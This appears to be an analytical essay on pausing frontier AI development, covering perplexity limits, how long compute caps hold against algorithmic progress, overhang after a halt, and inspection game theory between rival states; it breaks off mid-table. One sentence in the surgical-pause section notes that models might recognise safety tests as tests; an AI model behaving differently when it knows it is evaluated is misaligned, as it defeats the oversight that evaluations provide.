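### A limit on perplexity

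OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting a property of the model instead of its hardware. The property is perplexity, the measure that might partly set the thresholds in OpenAI's November proposal. In the test, the model reads a passage one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

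perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Pachocki himself named four difficulties. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a neutral third party could solve the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same text. The missing link to particular dangerous abilities and the unknown minimum bear mainly on when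 to impose a limit, and the three writers would impose one now.

They worry much more about the third. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough that post-training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

They add two objections of their own. One is that companies can game the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z gives that letter a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, even though it might be highly capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one, and some honest changes to training would also alter the number.

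The other problem is overhang, meaning unused means of progress that build up during a halt and speed development afterwards. Companies could keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from fully using, and someone outside the agreement could steal those methods or obtain them through a leak. Larsen and colleagues say almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. They still favour the proposal, mainly because people can improve a weak common standard. I would rank it below the chip plans as a way of stopping AI development, but it requires much less of governments, and companies could adopt it without a treaty.

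### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what would have to happen for a regime like MIRI's to become impossible, and classifies each development by how hard it would be to reverse. It does not predict a point of no return, on the grounds that probably no one could recognise one in advance. The timings below are rough and come from other evidence in this article.

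| Development | Could governments reverse it? | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread too widely to find | With difficulty | The stock may grow tenfold by the end of 2028 |
| Developers learn to train frontier models across many small sites | With difficulty | Unknown; the largest attempt reached 0.1 per cent of frontier scale |
| Better algorithms cut the compute that a dangerous model needs | Almost impossible | Under way, at 3 to 60 times a year by different estimates |
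| A company trains a model that can automate AI research | Almost impossible | Perhaps 2027 |
| Somebody releases the weights of such a model | Almost impossible | Perhaps six months or more after the first one |
| People and businesses come to depend on advanced AI | With difficulty | Gradual, and under way |
| States refuse inspection | Yes | Possible at any time |

Most of the political failures can be reversed, unlike most of the technical ones. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year. But once a dangerous model exists, deleting it would not restore the earlier situation, because nobody could prove to a rival that every copy was gone. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox.

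*The Closing Window* counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop one that could kill people directly, even if it could not do so itself. The superhuman researcher that Lifland and his colleagues expect in 2027 would meet that definition, and within about a year it could be too late for a regime that controls only training. If Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does in real work, governments have longer. Neither view justifies delaying cheap measures, such as recording where chips go, because little is lost if the danger turns out to be remote, though expensive measures are harder to justify in advance.

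### Cost, power and states that refuse

The MIRI researchers concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose losses on industry and financial markets. Supporters of all three plans answer that people would keep the AI they already have. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Keeping existing AI would limit the losses of customers more than those of investors, who have paid for data centres expecting better models. MIRI also argues that regulators already go to great expense over risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction. That argument is persuasive to someone who accepts the 10 per cent figure, which comes from surveys and expert guesses, and who also thinks the halt would remove most of the risk.

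Many people will worry more about who holds the controls. An authority that can see and switch off the world's AI chips could favour its friends, and MIRI's council would start with only two members, the governments that other countries have most reason to fear. MIRI acknowledges the risk of authoritarianism but thinks the present course is riskier. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that the owners of the approved models would become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them. Plan A responds to these concerns most fully, with published research and dozens of companies at the frontier, but someone would still have to decide who may train which models.

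Some critics also fear surveillance of ordinary computer users. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of Plan A's text, replies that the rules would cover specialised chips and not phones or laptops. This is a good reply for now, but *The Closing Window* accepts that control through compute would become infeasible if algorithms improved until a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. As a halt went on, it would increasingly need either surveillance of ordinary users or limits on research, which Plan A's defenders dislike.

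A small country that refused to join could not get far alone, because it would need chips from the coalition's suppliers. The MIRI draft adds sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, measures to "disrupt" the work. It also offers countries that join security and access to AI infrastructure. *The Closing Window* warns that some countries might hoard chips before the rules came in. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that even a competent secret project begun before the deal would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had when the deal was signed.

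Fithian thinks suppliers could slow China or the United States a lot if either refused to pause, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than persuading it to join. Sabotaging or bombing a superpower's data centres could start the kind of war that a halt is supposed to prevent. All three plans therefore assume that both governments want a halt, and the chips can do no more than help them trust each other.

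## How long a limit on computing power would hold

Inspectors could hold training runs below a fixed amount of compute for years, but researchers would keep learning to do more with that amount. A dangerous model that takes a thousand times the permitted compute today might take a hundred times in a few years, then ten, and eventually it would fit under the cap. A developer could then train it legally, or on a small cluster that nobody was watching.

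### The holding time

Suppose a dangerous model would take *C* operations to train with today's methods, and the cap is *K*. If better methods divide the requirement by *r* each year, it falls to *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. The cap stops holding after *T* years, when the requirement has fallen to the cap:

*C*/*r*ᵀ = *K*.

Let *G* be the gap at the start, *C*/*K*. Then *r*ᵀ = *G*, and taking logarithms gives

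*T* = ln(*G*) / ln(*r*).

With a gap of 1,000 and an *r* of 3, *T* is 6.91/1.10, or about 6.3 years. Published estimates of *r* run from about 3 to 60, which gives these holding times in years:

| Gap (*G*) | *r* = 3 | *r* = 6 | *r* = 16 | *r* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

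Tightening the cap adds little time. A cap ten times lower holds for only 2.1 more years if *r* is 3, and about seven more months if *r* is 60. Slowing research has a larger effect. Halving ln(*r*), which means replacing *r* with its square root, doubles the holding time whatever the gap. For example, if *r* fell from 9 to 3, a cap with a gap of 1,000 would hold for 6.3 years instead of 3.1. To double the 6.3 years by tightening the cap, governments would have to make it a thousand times lower.

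The gap of 1,000 is an assumption, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. It is roughly the ratio of the compute used by today's frontier models to the higher threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ operations. Fithian's estimate of the chips and months used to train GPT-6 Astra implies about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times the threshold, if each chip did as much useful work as an H100. Newer chips are faster, which would raise the estimate. If a dangerous model needed ten times as much compute as today's frontier models, the cap would hold for another 2.1 years at an *r* of 3. If someone secretly used ten times the permitted compute, it would hold for 2.1 fewer years.

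Governments could also keep lowering the cap. The treaty lets them change its thresholds, and its drafters at MIRI accept that as a dangerous run comes to need less compute, the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch would shrink by the same factor. Lowering the cap works until the dangerous run fits on hardware ordinary people own. A gaming graphics card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second could do about 10²¹ in a year of fairly efficient use, a millionth of a 10²⁷ run. Ignoring the card's small memory, a run that starts out needing 10²⁷ operations would come within the card's reach in 12.6 years at an *r* of 3, or 3.4 years at 60. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* doubts that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and calls doing so morally undesirable even if it worked.

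### Where the estimates of yearly progress come from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely cited figure. It uses more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of text, to estimate how much compute a given score required each year. The requirement halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes *r* about 2.8, which people usually round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. A gap of 1,000 is almost exactly ten halvings, so on this evidence alone the cap could last from about 4 to 12 years.

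Two later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's, from December 2025, is around 6 with a wide uncertainty interval, and a researcher at MIRI has put the figure at 16 to 60, although MIRI's own draft treaty uses 3. The estimates range from 3 to 60 partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining and measured how well a model predicts text. Their data stop in 2023, before reasoning models, and leave out most of what developers gain from post-training. The MIRI researcher's figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls. It includes everything that helps later developers catch up, such as better data and distillation from stronger models.

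The measured rate of progress also depends on the target chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applies one simple method to programs that recognise images. The compute needed to label 60 per cent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every 0.67 months, or about 20 days. Over a year, the first rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 and the second by a factor of about 250,000, which could not last. A likely reason for the difference is that the first system to reach a new level wastes compute, and later developers quickly find ways to match it with less.

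The rate to use when planning a cap depends on whether anyone has already trained the dangerous model when the cap begins. If nobody has, developers under the cap have no stronger model to copy, and a rate estimated from how fast developers catch up is probably too high. If a company has trained one, and its outputs or weights get out, others can learn from it, and the figures of 16 to 60 become much more relevant. The same cap could then hold for about two years instead of six, which is another reason to start a halt before such a model exists.

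Some of the measured progress in methods may also depend on increases in computing power that a cap would prevent. Ho and colleagues estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with individual innovations removed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at that scale, and they estimated that the ones they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Multiplying the gains from separate tests implied a combined improvement of 21.7 times, but a model with all of the innovations was only 7.9 times as efficient.

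Their explanation is that some methods help more as the training run grows. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of the LSTM, the design it largely replaced, to reach an easy target, and 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017, they estimated an advantage of about 77 times. Compute budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year, so developers kept getting more out of a method they already had. These gains look like steady invention if one tracks them only by year.

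If small-scale efficiency improved less than a hundredfold in eleven years, *r* at that scale was below about 1.5, and a gap of 1,000 would last more than 16 years. That estimate is probably too long for the caps people have proposed, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and a run of 10²⁴ operations is large enough to get the full benefit of the transformer. Still, the result suggests that *r* would fall somewhat once compute stopped growing, and would fall further under a very low cap than under a high one.

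### Whether a cap would slow research

A cap could also lower *r* by denying researchers the compute for their experiments. Peter Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI treaty, tested this on past inventions in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original publication. He also recorded how powerful the hardware was, since some methods need little total computing but many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across machines, took negligible operations but required hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

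Barnett then asked which of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. A limit of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half, and MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep twice that many outside a monitored site. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

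Losing half of the innovations would have halved ln(*r*) and doubled the holding time if they had all been worth the same, but the best ones were not those that took the most computing power. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, well within both limits. MIRI's drafters cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. If governments divided MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ operations by three every year, it would take more than nine years to become low enough to block the original transformer experiments.

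The opposing argument is that an idea from a small experiment is worth little until somebody has tried it at scale. Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each innovation, and most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. A well-known mistake shows why that checking matters. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the rules gave too little to data. Researchers have since traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. Gundlach and colleagues explain that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules perform about equally well at small scale, and that the compute wasted by following Kaplan's becomes noticeable only in bigger runs.

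This objection is weaker than it looks, because the training run that finally makes a cap ineffective would itself be within the cap. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, researchers could test their methods at the scale at which they meant to use them, without needing to know what happens at 10²⁷. They would also adapt by choosing experiments that use less computing power and stopping the unpromising ones early. Barnett thinks scarcity might push them towards methods that work well with little computing power, which would undermine a cap fastest.

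However, among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If the trend continued, the typical such innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ operations and the computing power of about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels could then begin to slow research. But the trend may reflect the compute researchers had, which grew every year, rather than the compute they needed. Halving ln(*r*) therefore seems near the top of the plausible range for a cap alone, unless the cap is low enough to stop a good deal of ordinary university research.

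### AI systems as researchers

All the estimates of *r* above cover years in which people did nearly all the research. During a halt, researchers could use existing AI models to help them. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on how much difference this makes, but its results need converting because METR measured how fast benchmark scores rose rather than how fast the need for compute fell.

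Scores rise when developers use more compute or use it better. METR ruled out faster growth in compute, so the speed-up must come from better methods. Suppose that compute and methods had each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If total progress rose to 1.9 times its old rate and compute still contributed 0.5, the contribution from methods rose from 0.5 to 1.4, or 2.8 times its old rate. Multiplying ln(*r*) by 2.8 raises an *r* of 3 to about 22 and cuts the holding time for a gap of 1,000 from 6.3 years to 2.2.

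The even split is an assumption, and the speed-up estimate is uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. With the same split, the limit would hold for 3.9 years if the speed-up were 1.3 times, and for 1.3 years if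 it were 3 times.

There are also signs that earlier estimates were too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It adds that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a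 year away.

A cap would interrupt that extrapolation, at least for a while. Anthropic's acceleration came from a series of stronger models, each helping to build the next. If nobody may train a stronger model, AI help would stay at roughly the level of the best model that existed when the halt began, though developers could still gain by running more copies or giving the models better tools. A cap would also take away some of the enormous supply of chips that Anthropic's researchers had for experiments. So *r* would probably jump to a higher level and stay there, rather than rise every year.

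The level depends on when the halt starts. METR reported that AI still worked mainly as an assistant at Anthropic in October 2026. A halt that began then would have to hold against progress by people with very good assistants. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a halt that began after it arrived would have to hold against progress by huge numbers of AIs working as tireless experts. If these raised ln(*r*) to ten times its historical value, a gap of 1,000 would last about seven and a half months. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months, but according to Infobae, METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the work and has little confidence in this conclusion.

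### What a ban on research could add

Limits on research, such as those in the MIRI treaty, act on ln(*r*) directly. The treaty's drafters say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the halt last. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can push the frontier forward. A ban would end most of these people's jobs, along with the conferences and publications through which they learn from one another. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list. Finding a new method in one of these runs would show that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

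If the ban on research removed half of progress as measured by ln(*r*), a gap of 1,000 would last 12.6 years at a starting *r* of 3. If it removed nine-tenths, the formula gives 63 years, which is too long to take literally, since the chips, the governments and perhaps the whole approach to AI would have changed by then. With help from AI at the level estimated for Anthropic, the two figures would be about 4 and 22 years. Even a research ban that lets much of the progress through can therefore prolong a cap more than a large cut in the cap would.

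Nobody knows how well a limit on computing power would be obeyed. The history of restrictions on recombinant DNA research suggests that scientists who work openly mostly comply, but the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that a determined government may not. A secret programme would make slower progress because it would have to discover for itself what thousands of other researchers used to publish. But it could use existing AI models to help with the research. Inspectors might notice scientists disappearing from university staff lists to join a secret programme, but the use of AI models would leave no such sign.

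Research also moves in jumps, while the formula assumes steady progress. A discovery as large as the transformer, with its factor of 7.2, would take about 1.8 years off the holding time at an *r* of 3. If a ban had halved ln(*r*), the same discovery would take off 3.6 years, because it would equal more years of the slower progress. MIRI's drafters worry more about such jumps than about steady progress, since governments can see steady progress coming and lower the cap in time. They also worry that somebody might succeed with a different approach to AI that needs little compute. No cap on training would hold back such an approach for long.

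### How long people expect a halt to hold

Estimates for a halt range from six months to several decades, mostly because they describe different halts. Setting *G* at 1,000 and solving for *r* gives the fastest yearly progress that each of the longer ones could survive:

| Halt | Expected length | What it depends on | Highest *r* it could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone (MIRI) | About six months | How soon a Chinese company catches up | – |
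| The United States and China only (MIRI) | A couple of years | How soon the next closest developer catches up | – |
| The hardwired pause | About ten years | Replacement of training chips, and slow gains in efficiency | 2.0 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Twenty years | Rules that prevent superintelligence throughout | 1.4 |
| Heavy limits on compute, with research left free (a participant in the discussion of Plan A) | 15 to 30 years | Progress that depends mainly on compute | 1.6 to 1.3 |
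| The full MIRI treaty | Decades, if necessary | Worldwide membership and a working ban on research | 1.3 for thirty years |

The two shortest estimates are of how long others would take to reach the present frontier, not of how soon better algorithms would make a cap ineffective. MIRI's drafters add that nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

Every figure in the last column is below the historical rate of about 3. Ten years is still a reasonable estimate for the hardwired pause, because that plan not only sets a cap but also shrinks the compute available for a forbidden run as owners retire old chips, so the gap grows. At an *r* of 3, a gap of about 59,000 would last ten years. At an *r* of 6, the gap would have to be about 60 million to last as long, which would leave a violator with fewer than sixteen H100s for a year even if the forbidden run needed 10²⁷ operations.

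The guess of 15 to 30 years with research left unrestricted is harder to defend. If *r* is 3, even 15 years requires a gap of 14 million. The guess could be right if Gundlach and colleagues are right about small-scale progress and governments cut compute very deeply. But Barnett's catalogue is evidence against it, because so many important ideas came from small experiments. The guess also leaves out the help that researchers would get from AI.

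The formula does not apply to Plan A's ten-year delay, because the plan lets compute grow and relies on the United States and China to control what developers do with it. It applies only partly to the MIRI treaty, whose drafters chose decades because they think alignment might take that long, not because they calculated that the limits would last. They say a pause of perhaps five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A gap of 1,000 would last five years if *r* stays below 4, which is possible if the halt starts before AI can do research alone and research slows at least a little. With today's AI assistance and no limits on research, two to four years is a better guess.

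Governments might abandon the cap before it stops working. The MIRI drafters expect that leaders could one day weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. As the computing power needed for a dangerous model fell towards an amount that a secret project could hide, each government would have more reason to suspect the others and more to lose by being the last to leave the agreement.

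## How much delay is left when a halt ends or a rival stays out

A halt can end because it expires, because better methods get around its limits, or because a government withdraws. If factories kept making chips during the halt, companies then have far more compute than when they stopped training, and they can use all of it at once. This overhang makes progress faster than it was before the halt, so some of the delay disappears.

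AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. After a halt, developers might quickly catch up to where they would have been without it, leaving little lasting delay. Or they might resume at their old pace, so that a one-year halt delays every later model by a year. The result would probably be somewhere in between. One way to judge where is to estimate how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of the same size in 2018, with the methods of the time. If the 2018 model would have been only slightly weaker, developers lacked compute, and a large supply of new chips would let them catch up fast. If it would have been much weaker, methods mattered more, and a halt that also stopped research would leave developers further behind.

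### The catch-up formula

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a formula for the cases in between. He measures research capacity by how fast developers can make progress with the compute they give to research. In his own scenario, capacity doubles every year, because compute quadruples and he assumes that four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. The example here assumes, for illustration, that capacity triples every year.

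Suppose developers stop all work on more capable AI for 12 months, starting now, while their stock of chips keeps growing:

1. Choose a unit of research so that, without a halt, developers would do 2 units in the coming year. Because capacity triples, they would do 6 units in the year after that.
2. A milestone one year away therefore takes 2 units, and a milestone two years away takes 8.
3. During the halt they do none.
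4. When they resume, their capacity is three times what it is today. They finish 2 units in 5.6 months, so the nearer milestone arrives after 17.6 months instead of 12.
5. They finish 8 units in 14.2 months, so the further milestone arrives after 26.2 months instead of 24.

The 12-month halt has delayed one milestone by 5.6 months and the other by 2.2. In general, if capacity multiplies by *g* each year and a halt of *d* years starts now, a milestone that was *t* years away arrives after *T* years, where

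*g*ᵀ = *g*ᵗ + *g*ᵈ − 1.

In Gan's model, stronger AI systems also speed up research, but this doesn't change the answer, because each system speeds it up by the same amount whenever it arrives.

The same reasoning shows what happens if governments stop the growth of capacity, with or without stopping the laboratories. The table gives the delay in months for a measure that lasts one year:

| What stops for 12 months | Milestone one year away | Two years away | Three years away |
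|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, while capacity triples | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Laboratories, while capacity doubles (Gan's rate) | 7.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Growth of capacity, while laboratories keep working | 7.0 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Stopping the laboratories mostly delays what they were about to build, whereas stopping the supply of chips delays everything that comes later. A year without new chips delays a milestone two years away by nearly five times as much as a year without research. A partial limit on chips also adds delay. If the laboratories stop for a year and the growth rate of capacity halves during that year, milestones one and two years away slip by 8.4 and 6.9 months. The figures for chips assume that factories don't make up the lost production afterwards. If they kept their machines ready and then ran them harder, some of this delay would disappear.

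Governments could also preserve the delay by limiting the share of compute that developers spend on making models more capable after the halt ends. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory normally spends half its compute on this research. After a year's halt it has four times as much compute. If it may then spend only an eighth on the research, it has as much research compute at each stage as it would have had a year earlier, and it reaches every milestone 12 months late. It can use the other chips to serve customers or study safety. Such a rule needs auditors who can tell what each part of a data centre is doing, but it would let chip factories stay open.

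The formula leaves out two factors that affect the delay. More chips can't make up for all the lost time, because a training run takes months and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which would lengthen the delay. But people and existing AI models could keep looking for better methods during the halt, as they could under a cap on compute, and that would shorten it.

Faster progress after a halt also leaves people less time to react. Gan's other paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outdoes the best human scientists. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. After a three-year halt at the start, the leading country gets through it in 3.6 months, five times as fast. The halt still delays the end of the period by almost 22 months. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes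 two objections, that overhang makes a pause less useful and that it makes a pause harmful. The formula supports only the first. A pause does harm only if the faster progress afterwards adds more danger than the extra time removes.

### Whether other technologies caught up after a pause

If overhang were common, the history of technology should contain examples. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases where an outside cause stopped a steady trend and progress then surged as developers used inputs that had improved in the meantime. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries on costs and production and one with 21 case studies, and concluded that there are no good examples.

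The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people spent much money on fast cars, so the record might have risen more smoothly if it had mattered more.

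Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, with a pause and then a return to the old trend. But that pause happened because engineers were stuck on a problem they could solve only by making three changes at once, so it doesn't show what happens when a government imposes a pause. Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient, but he could find no comparable prices. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but many other things affect how much people drink.

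He suggests several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, because the people who won it are still there and the industry that opposed it is weaker. Investors and students leave a field that might be banned again. Suppliers sell less during a ban, so they have less reason to improve their products.

These explanations fit the AI of 2023, when AI Impacts published them, better than the AI of late 2026. Frontier companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so they depend less on hype. Most plans for a halt would also let people keep using existing models, which would sustain some demand for chips. Demand would still fall, since Anthropic spends most of its compute on research, training and internal use rather than on serving customers. The argument about permanent bans allows for overhang, but implies that developers would seldom be free to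 use the accumulated chips, which would make the delay longer than the formula gives. That extra delay would not apply to a pause that ends on schedule.

The most important objection, raised by a reader at AI Impacts, is that AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. In most technologies, by contrast, progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so a pause in that research leaves nothing to catch up with. The land speed record supports the objection. It is the only case where a burst of progress followed a pause, and drivers had mainly been waiting for a better input.

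In an online discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one reader proposed warships. The great powers agreed in 1922 to limit their navies, and the limits ended in 1936. Heninger checked total tonnage, which seemed to show a burst of growth for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He also learned that the data were wrong by a factor of ten in places. The reader replied that only aircraft carriers mattered, and estimated that the American carrier fleet grew from 7.3 at the start of the war to 61.2 in 1945, counting each small escort carrier as three-tenths of a full-sized one. Aircraft had kept improving while the treaties limited ships, much as chips could keep improving during an AI pause. Another reader objected that the United States was fighting Japan and would have built many ships anyway. The case therefore proves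 little, except that a war can lead a country to spend the money needed to use an overhang quickly.

Some examples from AI also overstate how much hardware would improve during a pause. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagined a three-year pause during which Nvidia released three new graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. Nvidia has usually taken about two years between such cards, so three releases would take closer to six years.

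Heninger's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI would always jump back to its old trend. It is weaker evidence that AI would only resume its old pace without catching up, because few of his cases had an input that improved as fast as AI chips do. The formula is probably the better guide for a pause that has a fixed end and leaves chip factories open.

### A pause by the leader alone

These calculations assume that everyone stops. If only the leader stops, its halt can last about as long as its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a debate about pausing AI, describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader would stop just before it built dangerous AI and resume just before its rival caught up. Stopping that late makes the pause more useful because researchers learn more about controlling a dangerous system from models that resemble it. A single company could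 do this without a treaty, and OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind have both promised something similar.

The catch-up formula gives another reason to wait, because a halt that starts later causes a longer delay. Suppose dangerous AI is two years away and capacity triples yearly. A 12-month halt delays it by 2.2 months if the halt starts now, 5.6 months if it starts in a year, 8.4 months if it starts in 18 months, and 10.1 months if it starts in 21 months. The delay falls to zero if the halt starts after somebody has built the system.

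That makes the timing very hard to judge, and progress may be fastest just when a company needs to stop. In Gan's 18-month scenario, AI gets halfway from its starting ability to its final one after about 15 months, and covers the last quarter of the distance in about one month. A company that meant to stop three-quarters of the way would have only weeks to notice that it had got there, using tests that its models might recognise as tests. If it stopped too late, it would waste the whole opportunity, not just the part of its lead that it would waste by stopping too early. Supporters of a surgical pause therefore recommend cautious estimates of both how near the danger is and how far behind the rival is.

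The leader may have more time than its lead suggests. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months but thought China would need about a year to catch up with a halted America. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how both can be true. A follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. If its own research closes *a* of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of whatever gap is left, then it closes a gap of *G* in

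(1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, so the follower has to do the last part mostly alone. To match a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, Gan's full model needs diffusion to close 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and to supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has observed these percentages. They follow from the two estimates by Lifland and colleagues, and would change if those did.

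A leader that loses its lead may also win it back, because it too has unused chips. In the same paper, if the follower keeps working while the leader waits for three years, the follower moves in front, but the leader is still the first to reach AI that outdoes the best scientists, because the follower's own research is only about 13 per cent as fast. The more the overhang shortens the delay from a pause, the better it protects the country that paused. This would not much reassure a government that worried about what its rival might do during two years in front.

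Politics could also change when a pause ends. Nora Belrose expected that as other countries caught up, growing pressure to end a pause would make it hard to lift the restrictions gradually. Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of Mechanize, worried instead that a pause might continue long after its planned end, as some supposedly temporary moratoria have. Belrose's worry seems more likely to come true if a strong rival has stayed out, and Barnett's if nearly everyone has joined.

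### A pause by two rivals

If two rivals stop together, neither gains on the other, so their pause can outlast the leader's head start. But each rival will keep to the pause only if it would have time to respond if the other cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how that time shrinks.

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level where the leader stopped. Both countries then comply for 24 months. The follower is still as far behind, but its compute has doubled every six months and is now 16 times as large. Its research capacity has grown fourfold, and it would now need only 5.74 months of secret work to catch up. The time falls by about half rather than by three-quarters because most of the follower's early progress would come from copying the leader's methods, and in the model extra compute doesn't speed up copying.

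To find when the agreement fails, Gan gives each country the same values for the possible outcomes: 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 for cheating successfully, 1 if both race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other cheats. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in a race. The argument then has these steps:

1. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors discover a breakout in time. Cheating is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 on average, and this must not exceed 2.5. So *p* has to be at least 32 per cent.
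2. The faster the follower could catch up, the more inspection it takes to reach 32 per cent.
3. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on inspection.
4. At the cost of inspection that Gan assumes, 1.5 buys enough only while the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up.

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it:

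| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of complying, after paying for inspection | Better than a race (value 1)? |
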